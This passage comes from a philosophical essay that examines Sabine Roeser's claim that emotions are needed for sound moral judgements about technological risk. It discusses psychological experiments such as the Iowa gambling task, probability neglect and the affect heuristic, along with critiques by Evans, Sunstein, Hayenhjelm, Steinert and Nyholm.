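Roeser also cites the Iowa gambling task, a card game that Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa published in 1994. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards from four decks. Each card pays $100 in two of the decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carry a penalty. After penalties, ten cards from a $100 deck lose the player $250, while ten from a $50 deck gain $250. Players aren't told this, but healthy people usually moved towards the $50 decks as they played, while patients with ventromedial damage kept going back to the $100 decks.

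In a 1997 experiment with ten healthy players and six patients, the Iowa group also measured how much the players sweated. The healthy players began to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad deck, even before they could say what was wrong with it. The patients showed no such reaction. Three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad and still chose from them. To explain this, Damasio proposed that bodily feelings steer people away from bad options. A 1999 study by the same group found that patients with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain also chose badly, so Roeser's remark about amygdala patients and gambling has some support.

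Later experiments weakened Damasio's explanation. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned healthy players in more detail and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better, so they may have been acting on what they knew rather than on an unexplained feeling. In the original game, the bad decks begin with several wins and no penalties, so players first learn to like them and then have to change their minds. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah moved the losses to the start, and patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people. This suggests that the patients had difficulty giving up a first preference, which differs from Roeser's description of them as having "no risk inhibitions".

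Even on Damasio's reading, the game is weak evidence about public risks. Players can lose only their own play money, so there is no question of consent or fair distribution. The good decks are the ones with the higher expected value, a gain of $25 per card compared with a loss of $25 for the bad decks. Anyone who knew the contents of the decks and did a cost-benefit analysis would pick the same ones. If emotions help people to win, they help them reach the answer that calculation would give, but Roeser needs evidence about what calculation leaves out.

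A 2007 study by Michael Koenigs, Damasio and their colleagues comes closer. They gave moral dilemmas to six patients with ventromedial damage. In most kinds of dilemma, the patients judged much as other people did, but they were more willing to approve of directly harming one person to save several, for example by smothering a crying baby whose noise would give away a group in hiding. Hansson's repairman case involves a similar conflict between one person's claims and the total number of deaths, and these patients might well be more willing than other people to send him in.

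So emotion probably affects some of the judgements that matter to Roeser. The experiment cannot show that emotion improves them, since Greene and Singer would say that the patients were thinking more clearly. The patients also judged most dilemmas normally, which counts against the claim that every moral judgement needs a normal emotional response. The neurological evidence makes it likely that emotions help people notice and give weight to harms to individuals. The two patients injured in infancy give weak support to the claim that people need emotions to acquire moral concepts.

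### Evans's critique

In *Emotions as Aids and Obstacles in Thinking About Risky Technologies*, a chapter in the volume that Roeser edited in 2010, Dylan Evans objects to using such findings to support ethical intuitionism at all. He quotes Roeser's announcement of the 2007 Delft conference, according to which recent work in neurobiology, psychology and philosophy shows that people need emotions to be practically rational. Evans accepts this as psychology and had made similar claims himself, but he thinks it has no bearing on whether there are moral truths for emotions to perceive. He is right, because even if every good judge of risk relied on emotion, this might be a fact only about how human brains work.

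Evans makes the same complaint about cognitive theories of emotion. When these theories call an emotion a judgement of value, he says, "value" means only that something helps or hinders what a person wants. He calls it a "category mistake" to treat this as moral value. His description fits a neighbour's fear of the chemical plant, but it fits indignation less well because, as Wolff observes, people can be outraged by a risk they do not face. Evans could say that they want strangers to be treated fairly, but that desire already has moral content.

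Evans also accuses Roeser of arguing in a circle. As he reconstructs the argument in her Safety Science paper, without moral truths there would be no objective standard for judging a situation. People have clear moral intuitions that certain practices are wrong, so there must be moral truths. Evans replies that this works only if intuitions are reliable, which is what she set out to show. Roeser had anticipated the charge and called her argument an inference to the best explanation. Evans calls this "disingenuous". That is too harsh, because such an inference can treat the intuitions as data without assuming that they are true. But she then has to show that moral truth explains them better than upbringing or evolution does.

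Evans believes that all of Roeser's claims about emotion depend on the existence of objective moral truths. In her 2020 reply, Roeser defends such truths but says that people can accept her account of moral knowledge without believing in them. She seems to be right about the question of whether emotions are needed, because someone who thinks that fairness is a human convention can still ask whether people would notice breaches of it without sympathy.

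Evans proposes that emotions reveal what a person values. If an opponent of genetically modified crops is afraid, she is probably worried about harm to people's health. If she is angry, she may be thinking of corporations that profit at the expense of small farmers, and if she is disgusted, she may object to tampering with God's creation. Once her emotions have shown what concerns her, the argument can continue without them. Evans thinks that no moral issues remain at that point, only the statistics.

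Hansson's gas leak example shows why this cannot be all that remains. The managers and the repairman may agree on every probability, and agree that they want to avoid deaths, and still disagree about whether to send him in. Evans would say that they have different values and that neither side is mistaken. But the managers still have to decide, and cannot settle with more data, whether the repairman's claim to fair treatment outweighs the danger to the neighbours.

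## Whether emotional judgements about risk can be trusted

Even if sympathy helps Hansson's managers notice the repairman's claim, it may lead them to give that claim too much or too little weight. Roeser accepts that emotions are fallible, but her opponents hold that emotions distort judgements of risk systematically, and they have experiments to support this.

### Ignoring the odds

Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee reported one of these experiments in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked some people what they would pay to avoid a chance of a short, painful but not dangerous electric shock, and others what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The chance was either 1 per cent or 99 per cent. The median person would pay $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. For the shock, the median amounts were $7 and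 $10. Raising the probability 99-fold therefore multiplied the amount by 18 for the money, but by less than one and a half for the shock.

Sunstein uses this result as evidence of probability neglect, and thinks people may react the same way to a nuclear accident or a terrorist attack.

Roeser's concession about the size of risks does not fully cover this mistake, because the participants knew the probability and went wrong in how they used it. Someone willing to pay $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a shock should be willing to pay several hundred dollars, if she has them, to avoid a near certainty. The experiment does not show an error about moral acceptability, since nobody in it imposed a danger on anyone else and the participants had only their own comfort and money to think about. But it still gives Roeser a reason to worry. Indignation at an imposed risk ought to be weaker when the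 chance of harm is one in a billion than when it is one in ten, but if it responds to probability as dread of a shock does, it will be almost as strong in both cases.

It is less clear that emotion causes the neglect. Makani et al. (2024) cite several later studies in which people chose less well when the possible outcomes aroused strong feelings. In one, Thorsten Pachur and colleagues asked Swiss students what they would pay to avoid side effects of a medicine, such as memory loss and diarrhoea. They then used each student's prices to match choices about side effects with choices about money, so that the side effects were no worse than the losses by the student's own valuation. But people can multiply a sum of money by a probability, which they can't do with a side effect. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov argued in 2010 that this difference makes people less sensitive to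 probability when no money is involved.

Their explanation fits Roeser's 2012 complaint that researchers blame emotion for biases that have other causes because dual process theory assigns irrational perceptions to the emotional system. If they are right, emotion deserves less of the blame, but people's judgements are not any more sensitive to probability.

### Liking and danger

People who think a technology is very risky usually also think it brings little benefit. Finucane et al. (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, suspected that both opinions come from a general feeling for or against the technology. In their first study, people rated risks and benefits under time pressure, which left less room for analysis, and the link between high risk and low benefit became stronger. In the second, people read information meant to make them feel better or worse about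 nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Information about only the benefits, for example, also changed their ratings of the risks.

If the ratings measure how likely and how large the harm is, this is an error about the size of the risk. The usefulness of a reactor's electricity is not evidence of how likely the reactor is to leak. If anything, a large benefit might suggest a larger risk among technologies still in use, because people tend to give up those that are both dangerous and useless.

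Slovic's early surveys allow a kinder reading, because they suggested that laypeople mean more by "risk" than expected deaths. Someone who rates a useful technology as less risky may mean that its dangers are more acceptable, which is reasonable, because acceptability depends partly on benefits. But people also rate a technology as less beneficial once they learn that it is dangerous. The same defence covers this only if they use "benefit" as loosely as "risk".

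The experiment mostly shows the kind of error that Roeser concedes, but the concession weakens her position more than it may seem. Whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on how large it is, so a feeling that distorts the estimate also distorts the verdict. A neighbour who is outraged that the chemical plant's products all go to a distant city may come to think an accident more likely, and then treat that likelihood as a further reason for outrage. Roeser wants people to collect the numbers without emotion and then use emotion to judge acceptability, but the affect heuristic makes it hard for one person to keep these steps separate, at least without figures from somebody else.

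### Sunstein's moral heuristics

In 2005 Sunstein argued that people's moral intuitions about risks can be mistaken, as well as their judgements of how large the risks are. He thinks people rely on simple moral rules that work well in ordinary life, but also apply them where the reasons behind the rules no longer hold. He calls these rules moral heuristics. One of them condemns anyone who knowingly causes a death.

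Sunstein compares two hypothetical companies, each with 10 million customers. Company A knows its product will kill 10 of them, while Company B knows its product gives each of them a one in a million chance of dying. Either company could have removed the danger for $100 million, but neither did. Sunstein had no data on this pair, but he predicted that people would punish Company A more severely. Research on jury decisions supported him indirectly, since people punish a company more when it has weighed lives against costs in a formal analysis than when it has merely accepted a "risk".

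Ten million one-in-a-million chances of death add up to 10 expected deaths, so Company B has accepted the same loss as Company A. The actual number could vary, but the chance that nobody dies is less than one in 20,000. The companies also don't differ in consent or in who benefits. If people condemn only Company A, they are reacting to how the deaths were described. This would be an error about acceptability, a kind of error Roeser does not concede.

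An intuitionist can accept the example and deny that it discredits intuition. Roeser holds that ethical intuitions can result from reflection, and most readers who do the multiplication will probably stop thinking that Company A is worse. This second judgement is also an intuition, since they reach it without a moral theory, by comparing the two cases and seeing no difference that matters. Sunstein himself has little to appeal to except intuition. He admits that nobody can demonstrate a moral error the way one can demonstrate an arithmetical error. His own standard, weak consequentialism, holds only that social consequences matter along with other things, and people accept it because it seems right to them.

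Particularists might even cite Sunstein in support, since he blames generalisations "wrenched out of context", and Dancy and Roeser also distrust general rules. But people who condemn Company A think they are responding to the case and do not notice themselves applying a rule. Sunstein borrows an image from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who knew the right answer to a probability puzzle but still felt a little man in his head jumping up and down and shouting the wrong one. If an overextended rule can feel like insight into a particular case, people cannot tell the two apart by feeling alone.

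Another of Sunstein's examples comes from an experiment in which Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two equally priced cars. In a serious accident, drivers of the first had a 2 per cent chance of dying from the crash. Drivers of the second had a 1 per cent chance, plus a 0.01 per cent chance that the airbag would kill them. More than two-thirds chose the first car, although people preferred a 1.01 per cent risk to a 2 per cent one when none of the risk came from an airbag. Sunstein thinks they were punishing a betrayal, which makes sense with a dishonest babysitter but not with an airbag. He allows that the choice may be a matter of taste, since the buyers risked only their own lives, but it would be difficult to defend if they would choose the same car for their children.

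But Sunstein's diagnosis does not fit every intuition that conflicts with the numbers. In Hansson's gas leak case, a reader can compare the expected deaths and still think it wrong to send the repairman, whereas readers would probably give up the judgement against Company A after doing the arithmetic. Sunstein would need some other reason to call the judgement about the repairman a mistake.

### Correcting emotions

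After the early papers, mainly between 2010 and 2012, Roeser worked out how people should correct their emotions. A fear based on a false belief about accidents calls for better information. Roeser admits that providing it often fails, since people who are afraid of flying usually stay afraid after learning how safe it is. She therefore recommends presenting the facts in an emotionally accessible way. When people focus on a small risk from a technology, she suggests pointing out the technology's benefits.

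The affect heuristic makes the suggestion about benefits dangerous. Finucane et al. found that information about a technology's benefits changes what people think about its risks, and vice versa. Someone who hears how much good nuclear power does may come to believe it is safer without learning anything about its safety. This could reduce an exaggerated fear to a sensible level, but it would reduce a justified fear just as easily.

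Roeser relies on reflection to correct emotions that are wrong about morality, because facts cannot correct them. She thinks this reflection can itself be emotional. *Emotions, Risk, and Responsibility* says that emotions can be "an object as well as a tool of critical reflection". Suppose a man is angry about plans for wind turbines near his house. If he imagines the lives of people beside a coal-fired power station, compassion may help him realise that he is protecting the view from his house at their expense. Roeser asks engineers likewise to put themselves in the place of people their technology might harm. She also thinks that novels can train people to do this.

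Roeser is more cautious about fear and disgust than about sympathy and indignation, because fear and disgust may reflect only a phobia or a prejudice. But she does not dismiss them. She cites a 2007 survey in which scientists worried more than the public about some risks of nanotechnology, and infers that their fear came from understanding the technology. This may be right, but knowledge does not protect anyone from bias, so knowing who feels an emotion is not enough to decide whether to trust it. Roeser herself says that enthusiasm and the need for funding can mislead experts. After the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, Fischhoff (2011) wrote in *The emotions of nuclear experts* that nuclear engineers feel many of the same emotions as the public, including anger and dread.

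### Is the correction circular?

People can use one emotion to correct another, just as they check their eyesight by looking again and their memory by trying to remember more. This may seem circular, but such checks can show a person that something is wrong by revealing a conflict. They are less useful when both sources share the same fault.

Compassion may have the same fault that Sunstein finds in fear. In an experiment published in 2007, Deborah Small, Loewenstein and Slovic gave people $5 for filling in a survey and invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger. People who read about one girl in Mali gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Those who received both the story and the statistics gave only $1.43. The statistics aroused little compassion compared with the girl's story. If people use compassion to correct their feelings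 about nuclear power, they may think of families who had to leave their homes after an accident and forget the victims of coal smoke, who are much harder to picture.

Three philosophers put related questions to Roeser in a 2020 symposium in the journal Science and Engineering Ethics. They were discussing her 2018 book, but some of their objections apply equally to the early papers. Hayenhjelm asked how anyone can tell whether a correction has made an emotion more accurate. She thought that without a standard of right and wrong, nobody could know that compassion was the right tool.

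Roeser replied that moral truth is the standard. People have only fallible ways of finding it, but the same is true of intuitionists who rely on reason. She recommended listening to others when people disagree, and staying humble when they agree, since a whole group can be wrong. Her answer explains what makes a moral judgement correct, but Hayenhjelm had asked how to recognise a correct one. Rationalists have no test for this either, but that is not a reason to trust emotions more.

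Roeser also says that people have to check facts, logic and moral understanding in different ways, and that observation and logic cannot replace emotional sensitivity. Her example is a racist who argues consistently from the belief that some people are worth less than others. Logic will not expose his mistake, she says, but compassion might. The example shows that consistency is not enough. But the racist may also feel sincere indignation when others treat the people he despises as his equals. Roeser can say that his indignation is mistaken and compassion is not only because she already knows that people have equal worth.

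Her third critic, Steffen Steinert, asked whether all ethical intuitions are emotional. Roeser partly conceded the point, answering that the typical ethical intuition is an emotion but that some may be purely rational. This helps with the charge of circularity, because people could then check an emotional intuition against a rational one. But Steinert also asked which kind gives better access to moral values, and her reply does not rank them, so people still have to decide which to believe when the two conflict.

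Some tests avoid the circle almost entirely. If a neighbour is indignant because nobody asked for her consent, her indignation should fade when she learns that the neighbours voted for the plant. It should not change when someone states the same odds in different words. Supporters and opponents of the plant can agree on such tests in advance. Someone who condemns only Company A fails a test of this kind. But a person's emotion could pass all of them and still lead her to give consent the wrong weight.

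### When two informed people disagree

Suppose two people agree on the facts about a proposed nuclear plant: the chance of a meltdown, the damage it would do, how long the waste would stay dangerous, and how many people would die from coal smoke if the plant weren't built. One of them feels indignant about leaving the waste to people who cannot object, while the other feels ashamed that her country still burns coal.

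Neither has made a factual error that could be corrected, and compassion can't be used to settle their disagreement because it supports both views. Roeser has set compassion for the victims of a nuclear disaster against compassion for the victims of coal mining. Real people also disagree in this way. In Atomic Insights' *Fossil fuel competition*, a pro-nuclear blogger describes watching a talk in which Roeser argued that emotions should have a place in debates about technology. He agreed with most of it and concluded that an emotional evaluation should favour nuclear energy.

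After a long conversation, each of the two might feel that the other's concern matters and still give it less weight. Roeser accepts that many different considerations matter morally, but she rejects the idea that different people have different moral truths. If one says that building the plant is right and the other says it is wrong, she holds that at least one of them is mistaken. She also thinks that feeling torn can be a sign of a real dilemma. She grants that moral emotions are more fallible in complex cases, but adds that reason is too. That is probably true, but decisions about nuclear power are nearly always complex, so her method helps least with them.

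The comparison with eyesight is also weakest here. Two people with good eyes will agree on the colour of a white wall in daylight, and if they did not, they would look for a fault in the light or in somebody's eyes. Roeser's theory gives two people who disagree morally no similar way to find out whose perception is at fault. In *In Evaluating Technological Risks, When and Why Should We Consult Our Emotions?*, Nyholm (2020) argues that reporting a perception of wrongness gives an opponent no strong reason to change sides, and that people have to offer arguments instead. Roeser agrees that she would not try to win a dispute that way, but she thinks that arguments eventually rest on basic moral beliefs, and the two people may have reached theirs.

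Nyholm thinks Roeser can do without moral perception. He argues that people should consult their emotions because emotions show them what they value, and ethical reasoning should take account of all their values. His example is a group of Arizonans who attacked self-driving cars that companies were testing on public roads. One man said he did not want to be "their real-world mistake". His anger points to a lack of consent, whether or not moral truths exist, though it does not justify slashing tyres. This version requires less trust in emotions, because an emotion can show what someone values without being right. But the racist's indignation also shows what he values, so people still need a way to decide which values deserve weight.

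Cost-benefit analysis could give the two people an answer only after someone had chosen how much to count a death from coal smoke today against harm from nuclear waste in a thousand years, which is what they disagree about.

People who judge a risk differently may still be able to agree on what to do. In The Philosophers' Magazine's *Uncertainty, Risk and Moral Emotions*, Roeser describes Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power after Fukushima as a surrender to public feeling without any debate. This is unfair, because although the government shut the oldest reactors at once, it also appointed an ethics commission, which held a televised hearing before parliament voted. Some members of the commission thought that no benefit could justify the harm a reactor might do. Others wanted to weigh that harm against the dangers of other energy sources. Both groups recommended giving up nuclear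 power within a decade because they believed Germany could replace it with something safer. Those who wanted to weigh the dangers might have voted to keep the reactors if they had thought coal was the only alternative.
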